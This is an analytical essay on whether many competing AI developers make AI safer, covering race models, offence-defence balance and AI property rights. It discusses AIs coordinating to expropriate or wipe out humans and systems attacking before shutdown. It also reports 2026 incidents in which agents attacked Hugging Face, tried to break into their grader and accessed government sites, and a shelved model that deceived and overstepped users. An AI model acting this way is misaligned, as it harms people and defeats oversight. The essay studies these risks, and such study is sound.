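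Raman and colleagues then examined ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations in eight categories. After adjusting for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, they found little sign that developers shared a common profile of strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 cases, a developer stayed relatively strong or weak in a category in every quarter. For example, Cohere stayed relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic stayed relatively weak in English. Chance alone would probably have produced fewer than one such case over ten quarters, though some persistence is expected because a developer's successive models resemble one another.

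The developers also formed clusters. Google's and Meta's models were stronger in creative writing and long conversations than in coding and mathematics, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in a different cluster. Overall specialisation rose at first and later fell. So developers have worked hardest where they trail the leader but have kept some distinct strengths, although these have become less pronounced.

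The study also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, to measure which models people use. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers, calculated with the same formula as *n*ₑff above, grew 2.7-fold. Equal power is one of the conditions for disagreements to average out, and power in this market has become more equal. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and a share of requests is a poor measure of power.

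This is good evidence that competitors with different strengths pursue similar targets, although Raman and colleagues don't claim to show that leaderboards cause it. All eight categories measure how well a model performs, so the developers' shared interest here is in capability. We can't tell from the ratings whether the models' values differ or whether the developers agree on anything else.

### AIs level with one another, and ahead of us

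In reply to Hanson's account of cooperation, Yudkowsky remarked that AIs might keep pace with one another and still leave humanity behind. He wrote that unless AIs had some innate concern for sentient life, they would all benefit from writing the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and he thought they could coordinate on this trivially. In his view, humans would then lose everything even if no AI ever gained an advantage over the others.

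Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions. He thought it would be hard for AIs to coordinate on exterminating humans while preserving the institutions. He also questioned whether AIs would be entirely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed them to be friendly.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how selfish creatures cooperate. Yudkowsky thought that human economies depend on an evolved sense of honour, without which people would need far more policing. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish agents can cooperate, and that the extra policing would be affordable. But Yudkowsky thought selfish AIs wouldn't have this difficulty, because an AI that can watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code has little need of honour. He feared a takeoff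 spread over many AIs because they could so easily cut humans out of their legal systems.

A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and that seizing it would cost the AIs a fraction *d* of their own wealth, because they would trust one another less. Seizure pays the AIs as a group only if

$$d < \frac{h}{1-h}$$

If humans own 1% of everything, AIs gain from seizing it only if the damage is below about 1%. If humans own half, AIs gain unless the seizure would destroy everything the AIs have. Humans would therefore be safer owning little. This fits Hanson's expectation that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", but probably would enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. Even unproductive ancients would then receive a tiny share of a vast income, enough to live on.

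But if the AIs can rob humans without making any AI feel less secure, *d* is close to zero and they gain from seizing human property, however little there is. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they could. Nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs concludes that the farmer is a thief, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not humans' property. They might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or build a new AI together that they all trust. Humans couldn't safely join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them.

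Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, defends a position close to Hanson's and adds that AIs should have property rights too. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards. But Alaskans also have relatives in other states and can vote, and any American can move to Alaska. The example therefore doesn't show that people's fear for their own property would be enough by itself to prevent expropriation.

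Assadi describes secure property as a rule that everybody keeps because everybody expects others to keep it. He argues that AIs would abandon it only if they could all see an equally obvious alternative, such as rights only for AIs or only for those best at coordinating. He doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because they will have reasons to hide their strengths and because neural networks are too opaque for one AI to verify another's promises by reading its weights. He also notes that a man selling ice cream on a beach keeps his property even though Amazon is vastly better organised than he is.

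Assadi points out that even the British in India, the Mongols and the conquistadors did not take everything. But in nineteenth-century Tasmania, British colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population and removed most of the survivors from their land. Assadi considers this the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. He infers that humans are in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly. Gradual change would mix humans and AIs in the same organisations. For example, if a person owns 3% of a company that AIs manage and mostly own, the AIs can't cancel that holding without showing that other shareholdings could be cancelled too.

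Much therefore depends on how quickly AI improves. In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5–10%. That figure may now be too low, because METR has since estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

In a later post, Hanson compared humans to retirees. If robots grow powerful gradually and obey the law at each step, he saw no more reason for them to exterminate us than we have to exterminate everyone over 100. The comparison is weaker because workers expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human. But AIs have reason to expect that newer systems will make them obsolete, which might give them an interest in rules that protect the obsolete. Assadi and the interviewer Daniel Filan discuss both the fear of being next and retirement for AIs in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*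 (2026).

### The cost of keeping humans alive

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, another LessWrong essay, assumes Hanson's peaceful scenario, in which many organisations share ideas, growth is worldwide, and no AI takes over. It argues that humans would still fare badly, because as AIs found better uses for land and energy, using them to keep biological humans alive would become less and less profitable.

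Suppose the land and energy that support one person cost $10,000 a year, and demand from AIs doubles that price every year. After ten years, they would cost about $10 million a year. A landowner could pay this out of rent, which would have risen just as fast, but someone who lives on wages could not unless wages had risen as fast too. The Foresight Institute's chapter is right that people could still trade with AIs that are better than them at everything. Comparative advantage guarantees that people would gain something from this trade, but not that they would earn enough to live on.

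Humans might also gradually lose trading partners. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Kaj Sotala cites a scenario by J. Storrs Hall in which AIs prefer to trade with one another because they communicate much faster than people do. The AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling every seven months. The AIs could take control of the world as a community, although no single AI could do so alone.

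The essay argues that ownership is unlikely to protect humans for long. It cites farmers displacing nomads and the enclosure of common land in England as cases where people took land by force once it was valuable enough to them. But Parliament authorized much of English enclosure, so it is a better example of how the powerful can change the law. Sotala says AIs might also do this, and adds that people often fall for legal deals that harm them.

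The essay also responds to Hanson's point about institutions by arguing that AIs would gain little from robbing one another, because an AI that uses resources badly can copy a better method. Biological humans can't do this, so taking their resources would increase efficiency much more. AIs could therefore see why the robbery would stop with humans, and *d* would be small. People might try to become more efficient by uploading their minds to computers and living on rent, but the essay suggests that even an uploaded brain would probably waste resources compared with an AI designed from scratch.

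This reasoning assumes that AIs place no value on human survival. If they value it even slightly, having many AIs could help. Suppose there are a million independent AIs, and each values a dollar spent on keeping humans alive a millionth as much as a dollar spent on its own aims. By Forethought's condition, that is just enough to make a joint deal worthwhile, unless the AIs prefer some other common project. But if they place no value on human survival, a million of them have no more reason to pay for it than one does. The essay concludes that alignment is necessary whether one AI pulls ahead or all advance together.

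## Does competition make developers less careful?

Competition may push every AI company to test less than it would like, because a company that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months to catch up. But companies that can do well without coming first have less reason to hurry, and each can learn from the others' mistakes.

### A race with one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about haste into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

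1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by neglecting safety.

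Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of ending up with a working AI. If one team cuts its safety to 0.82, it wins two races in three, and its chance of a working AI rises to 54%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's chance of a working AI is 25%, half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

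The same reasoning gives a formula for *n* teams. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

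A team that knows only its own capability takes bigger risks the weaker it is. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and *e* = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just under 0.2, which it would prefer to losing despite the risk. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, so that the second team can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. In general, a leader with a margin of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1.

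With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger, while knowing less about the teams' capabilities reduces it. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams have a 4.7% chance of disaster and five have 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is rarely weak.

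Developers today can judge roughly how good their rivals are from public benchmarks, so the last column is probably the most realistic, although companies also have private models. Its results weaken the argument for diffusion, because the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the second team, and leakage keeps that margin small. The flow of ideas that stops one developer from dominating would also take away a careful leader's room for precautions.

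### When second place is worth having

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI determines the outcome, whatever the losers build later. People who favor having many developers reject this assumption because they expect the second- and third-best developers to stay in business.

Scott Alexander, who warned in 2015 about what open research would let careless developers do, supports them on this point. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, he points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country now has electricity. Henry Ford's early success didn't stop Toyota from succeeding later. Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes.

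Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, so that a developer two years behind has a somewhat worse AI instead of none. He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which the United States might be six months behind China one day and find the next that China has fusion power and starships. He was sceptical that takeoff would be this fast, because a shortage of computing power so often limits AI development. He also argues that people are inconsistent when they call AI just another technology and yet say that we can't delay it for the sake of safety.

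We can put a consolation prize into the race model by treating 1 − *e* as the value of losing, *v*, compared with a value of 1 for winning. (Armstrong and colleagues think of *e* as hostility, but the arithmetic is the same.) For teams that don't know any capabilities, safety becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu}{n(1-v)}$$

With two teams and *μ* = 1, the safety level is 0.5 if losing is worth nothing, 0.67 if it is worth a quarter as much as winning, and 1 (complete safety) if it is worth half as much. With more teams, losing must be worth more for them to choose complete safety, at least 80% as much as winning for five teams and 90% for ten.

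If the losers also build powerful AI, they can cause disasters. With five developers whose systems each have an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. So a valuable second place makes each developer more careful but increases the number of systems that could cause a disaster.

Alexander's examples are also more reassuring for countries than for companies. A country that came late to electricity could buy generators, but a company that falls behind may lose its investors before it can catch up. And even if Alexander is right, chief executives will race if they all think the winner will take everything.

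### The slack that openness uses up

Bostrom argues that a leader in a tight race may be unable to pause to make its AI safe. Suppose a developer can design and test a reliable control mechanism only after the rest of its AI works, and that this takes six months. If its closest rival is three months behind and skips the control work, the rival will overtake it halfway through. Open publication of algorithms and code makes this more likely because it shrinks the leader's margin.

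Bostrom also considers precautions that make an AI less effective, such as a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If capability means the amount of work an AI can do, a leader whose capability doubles every three months needs a lead of about 20 months to use the safe design without falling behind. If capability doubles every two weeks, a lead of three months is enough. Faster progress therefore lets a leader use a slower design with the same lead, but it doesn't make room for six months of testing unless the testing speeds up too.

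Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

Bostrom favours some kinds of openness, such as sharing safety techniques and goals and letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also suspects that general openness would help safety research less than other AI research, since safety researchers would probably publish much of their work anyway.

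Slack makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety. In the race model the leader always does, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company might instead use a six-month lead to make its next model stronger or to buy up chips. Slack therefore helps most when the leader is already inclined to be careful.

Competition can sometimes also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, the company he runs, tries to create a "race to the top". When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This works only if safety-minded people can choose between several employers, which they couldn't if there were just one developer.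 Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that a leader also speeds up everybody else. He has an interest in believing that Anthropic's success makes AI safer, and he gives no figures to support that belief.

### Learning from systems that fail

Spreading AI development among many developers also has an advantage that race models leave out. If many imperfect systems are in use before any of them is overwhelmingly strong, developers can learn from those systems' failures how to build the next ones. Alexander similarly argues that when progress is gradual, developers can find and correct an AI's faults at one level before it reaches the next, but they have no time to do so if it improves a million levels overnight.

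More developers provide more chances to find a fault. Suppose a particular fault has a 5% chance of appearing in any one design in a year. Developers with only one design to observe will probably wait many years to see it, but with twenty independent designs, rather than copies of one model, there is a 64% chance that it will appear in at least one within a year. The developer that sees the fault must then tell the others, although competition gives it a reason to stay quiet.

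An incident in 2026 shows how this kind of learning can work. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He urges every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledges that similar but less severe ones have occurred at Anthropic. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong, whereas studying alignment on the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria.

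However, Amodei concludes that developers should slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. Trial and error works only if people have time to learn from a harmless failure before a stronger system repeats it. Having many developers produces more failures to learn from, but a race between them leaves less time to learn.

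### Races as role-play

Some researchers have studied AI races by asking people to act them out. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, each team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows how advances depend on one another. A facilitator then works out the combined result.

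Three senior facilitators reported that, in almost 200 hours of play, races were destabilising and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams made international agreements, but these often came under strain. The facilitators also found that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of governments, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

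These findings make it plausible that people in a race will look for agreements and then struggle to keep them, but they don't show how often real developers would do so. The designers built the game around a race and intended it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. There were no comparison games without a race, and players faced no real harm from the risks they took. The facilitators may also remember dramatic sessions better than others.

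### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

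In September OpenAI's agents again went beyond their instructions, this time by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

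During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

These decisions are evidence against the strongest claims about competitive pressure. A company with close rivals stopped training and gave up a release without waiting for them to do the same. In the race model, where each team cuts its precautions until further cuts would no longer benefit it, a team would never add precautions on its own.

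But OpenAI may have given up fairly little by taking these steps. The September pause lasted eleven days, whereas the control work in Bostrom's example takes six months. OpenAI had released three other models that month, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it could put chips to good use while it wasn't training on them.

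OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to be careful. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or uses their accounts without permission, so shelving such a model may just be good business. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A precaution that takes many months and customers never notice would be a harder test of whether developers stay careful under competition.

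We also can't tell how much competition contributed to the failures that made the pauses necessary. OpenAI was releasing models very quickly, which may have left less time to secure its test systems. But a company without rivals might also have underestimated its agents. The second pause does show that OpenAI's safeguards after the first pause weren't enough.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

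Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that the consequences of falling behind competitors push every leading company to invest too little in safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that their work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He says each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio rejects this reasoning because he thinks none of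 them is ready to build such AI safely.

His appeal is a judgement about what the companies are doing and doesn't measure how much of it competition causes. He also has a stake in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and needs staff. But Amodei, who runs one of the companies he criticises, partly agrees with him and also warns of a commercial race to the bottom. The pressure probably exists, since two people with such different interests both describe it, although neither can say how large it is.

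If many people followed Bengio's advice, companies might slow down because they couldn't replace them, or the public might take the danger more seriously. But the staff who remained would on average care less about safety, and companies would have less reason to compete for recruits who care about it. Amodei's race to the top depends on those recruits. Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing if safety staff have little influence over their company's decisions and people who leave can do more from outside.

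### Agreements to slow down

In the small race between two teams, an agreement to maintain complete safety would double each team's chance of a working AI. Company leaders have said they want something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that consensus may be difficult. OpenAI has since promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and to press for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

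A slowdown may also benefit whichever developer is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race. Followers that agreed to limit their progress would find it harder to catch up. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the broader charge that companies invent dangers for profit. He notes that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that unaffiliated experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still lead to rules that favour the leader.

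On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) The White House gave dates for some of the commitments in December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

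The Accord suggests that competitors will accept precautions more readily when their rivals accept them too. Auditors could help sustain such an agreement, because in the race model each team gains by secretly cutting its safety a little while the other complies. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside every leading company for the same reason. But evaluators could increase the danger if they also revealed how capable each company's models were, because the race model predicts more risk when teams know more about one another. Ideally, they would report on each company's precautions and reveal little about its progress.

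So far the companies have mostly made promises. The first deadline hasn't arrived, the commitments are voluntary, and a company can hire an auditor and create a safety team without delaying any models. Some developers close to the front, such as Amazon and Moonshot, also aren't among the six. If the six slowed down substantially, these developers could catch up.

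## Can many AI systems keep a dangerous one in check?

Even if rivals agree on precautions, one of them may still build a system that attacks people or helps someone else do so. People who prefer a single developer often compare AI development to drawing balls from an urn, an image Bostrom has used for inventions in general. Each new developer draws again, and although most balls are harmless, one bad ball might ruin everybody. People who favour many developers compare dangerous AI systems to criminals. Every society has some, and it survives because the law-abiding majority is much stronger.

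### One bad system or a bad majority

Suppose that each of 50 independent developers has a 2% chance of producing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%, against 2% for a single developer. This is the figure to worry about if one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe. If the dangerous systems would have to match the rest in strength, the chance that at least half of them fail together matters more. That chance is negligible if the failures are independent. It is 2% if they are perfectly correlated, for example because all 50 developers rely on the same flawed method.

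Real developers probably lie somewhere in between, since they train similar models on similar text. The table includes a case in which half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share:

| | One developer | 50, independent risks | 50, half the risk shared | 50, all the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one dangerous system | 2% | 64% | 40% | 2% |
| At least half the systems dangerous | 2% | Practically 0% | 1% | 2% |

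When AI systems share the same flaws, it is less likely that any of them will fail but more likely that many will fail together. Someone who thinks one bad system would be fatal should therefore prefer 50 developers who all make the same mistakes, while someone who relies on the majority of systems to keep a bad one in check should want the developers to be as different as possible.

A single developer also takes a new risk every time it builds a new system. If it builds 50 generations of AI with an independent 2% risk each, its total risk is about 64%, the same as if 50 developers each built one such system. Its advantage is that it can decide to stop, whereas 50 developers need an agreement or a regulator. A government could license each large training run and leave several developers in business, though one authority would then decide who may train large systems.

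Each developer's risk can also change. If one developer finds a reliable way to align AI, or shows convincingly that a common training method produces deceptive systems, everyone's later systems could be safer. But to bring the combined risk from 64% back down to 2%, the discovery would have to cut each developer's risk fiftyfold, to 0.04%.

Meanwhile, each failure may become more harmful. Fogelson and colleagues point out that models' scores on a misalignment test can improve while expected harm rises, because more capable models can do more damage when they misbehave. If misbehaviour becomes half as common every year but each instance does three times as much harm as the year before, expected harm grows by half every year.

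### What it takes to stop one system

Police can protect a city because a murderer usually kills few people before they catch him. If any resident could kill everyone in the city with something made in a kitchen, having a large majority of honest residents would not help much. Which row of the table matters therefore depends on the offence-defence balance.

We can put this into the same example. Suppose the 50 developers have equal resources, and stopping a dangerous system takes *k* times the resources it has. The careful developers can stop *m* dangerous systems at once if

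$$50 - m \ge km$$

With independent risks of 2% each, the chance that there are too many to stop is:

| Resources needed to stop one system (*k*) | Dangerous systems the others can stop | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the system has | 25 | Practically 0% |
| 9 times | 5 | 0.05% |
| 15 times | 3 | 1.8% |
| 24 times | 2 | 7.8% |
| 49 times | 1 | 26% |
| More than 49 times | 0 | 64% |

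Fifty developers are safer than one here as long as stopping a dangerous system takes no more than about 15 times its resources. Beyond that, the single developer's 2% is better. But this assumes that the careful developers notice the danger in time, act together and put all their resources into defence. If they use only a tenth of them, the limit falls to about 1.5 times.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (artificial general intelligences), expects well-behaved systems to fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the well-behaved systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society would solve these problems.

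A dangerous system may also be much stronger than the others. If it has ten times the resources of each rival, it counts as ten systems. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. In that case, a majority that can contain the strongest system this year might be unable to contain it next year.

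Buterin has nevertheless criticised the scenario *AI 2027* for being too pessimistic about defence. In a passage that Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* quotes, he objects that the leading AI's capabilities rise rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's stay roughly the same. With many developers, the defenders would have advanced AI too.

Dangerous systems might also attack before they are strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that expects its developer to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, or may overestimate its strength. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months can't wait until it is stronger. If early attacks failed, everyone else would learn of the danger. But a system that expects its successors to share its goals has less reason to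 hurry, so the absence of attacks wouldn't show that all the systems were safe.

### Cyberattack

A software company can search its own code for flaws before attackers see it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. AI makes this search cheaper. In August 2026, over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about the danger of AI-enabled attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the signatories expect models to keep getting better at attack and defence, and that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

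But many organisations don't make the repairs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left old weaknesses for AI to find and exploit. Its forecast is in the title of its notice, *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*. If each of 1,000 organisations has a 99% chance of withstanding a campaign, about ten will still fall to it. Most societies can recover from ten break-ins, but they may not recover if the ten include the power grid or if one flaw exposes all 1,000 organisations at once.

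The comparison with criminals therefore works best for cyberattacks. Defenders have advantages, can recover from many failures, and learn from each one. A majority of well-behaved AI systems can help at every stage, as long as someone installs the fixes.

### Biological weapons

One attacker can start an outbreak of a contagious disease, but defenders have to protect billions of people. Suppose an engineered virus infects 100 people and cases double every four days. There are 3,200 cases after 20 days and about 3.3 million after 60. Forty-nine friendly AI systems might design a vaccine on the day somebody detects the virus, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to take it.

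The majority helps more if it prepares before the attack. It could monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses, clean the air in public buildings, or check orders for synthetic DNA. However, checking orders works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker will look for one that doesn't.

Buterin is hopeful about biological defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a civilisation able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 should have wearable devices by 2030 that make and inject protection against infections in real time. He acknowledges that this argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules), which immune systems might fail to recognise. A highly capable attacker could also choose a method nobody has anticipated.

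His argument also depends on medicine improving before weapons do, and the strongest case for the urn is that it may not. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while the wearable device needs years of engineering and then billions of users. If AI helps with the pathogen in 2027 and the device arrives in 2030, the three years in between are dangerous, and good computer security would not shorten them.

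### Persuasion

With many developers, people can hear competing arguments from several AI systems. If one tells voters that a bank is about to collapse, another can check the claim. Buterin suggests going further by giving everyone an AI that runs locally, serves its user instead of a platform, and warns of attempts at manipulation.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes this on the LessWrong page *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He challenges Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicts that Buterin will struggle to explain how these protective tools get built. In the original scenario, corporate and political leaders already trust the misaligned AIs. Whoever builds the tools may well use those AIs to write the code, and the leaders may see no need for the tools.

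A choice of systems also protects people only if they use more than one. Someone who asks the same assistant about medicine, money and politics every day may never use any of its 49 competitors. The balance in persuasion is harder to judge than in the other two areas, partly because successful manipulation leaves no broken computer or sick patient for defenders to notice.

In all three areas, if a skill has a ceiling, cheap models eventually reach it, and more people can then develop technologies that might prove catastrophic. If there is no ceiling, the richest developers keep their advantage, which makes them better defenders if they are trustworthy and more dangerous if they aren't.

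### Open weights

When a company finds that someone is misusing its closed model, it can shut the account or change the model for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Users can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it where nobody else sees what they ask.

Open weights also increase the number of groups that could make a model dangerous. If 10,000 groups adapt a model and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of making it dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 63%. *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes a similar risk, in which individuals can afford much more computing power, research spreads quickly, and unsafe AI is much easier to build than safe AI.

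But defenders can download the weights too. A hospital can check its software without sending patients' data to another company, and a small country can protect its networks without depending on a foreign supplier. Outside researchers can study how the model works internally, which they usually can't do with a closed one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the public often finds faults that a developer's testers missed, and proposes opening up models earlier so that more people can look for them.

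Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model depends on the subject. A strong open coding model helps thousands of security teams as well as the criminals they face. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious helps fewer defenders, and a single attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. A developer could therefore release a model that is good at programming but leave the most dangerous biology out of its training data, although a determined user might add that knowledge back.

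### The lag as time for defenders

Open-weight models reach a given level of cyber skill some months after the best closed ones. During those months, defenders can use the stronger models to find and repair flaws before everybody has the tools to exploit them. If defenders repair half of the remaining weak systems every *h* months, the share still exposed after a lag of *L* months is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

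With a lag of four months, 6% of the systems are still exposed if *h* is one month, and 63% if *h* is six months. Lengthening the lag to seven months reduces the 63% only to 45%. For slow organisations such as hospitals and water companies, faster repairs would help more than lengthening the lag by a few months.

Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model before the public can. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model in September 2026, it said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If defenders get a model two months before its public release, and open-weight developers match it four months after, defenders will have had six months to use it.

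In their August letter, the companies themselves describe "a limited window" to strengthen defences, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that organisations have only months to prepare. Some signatories sell both AI and security services, so they profit when customers take such warnings seriously.

A short lag between the leader and its followers keeps any one developer from dominating, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare. Better distillation or a leaked method brings the followers closer to the leader on every skill, including the dangerous ones. Someone who wants many developers therefore has to hope that the lag is too short for the leader to dominate its rivals but long enough for defenders, such as hospitals, to update their computers.

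### Weaknesses in cryptography

One case shows how this can work. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them, and users have to switch to different algorithms.

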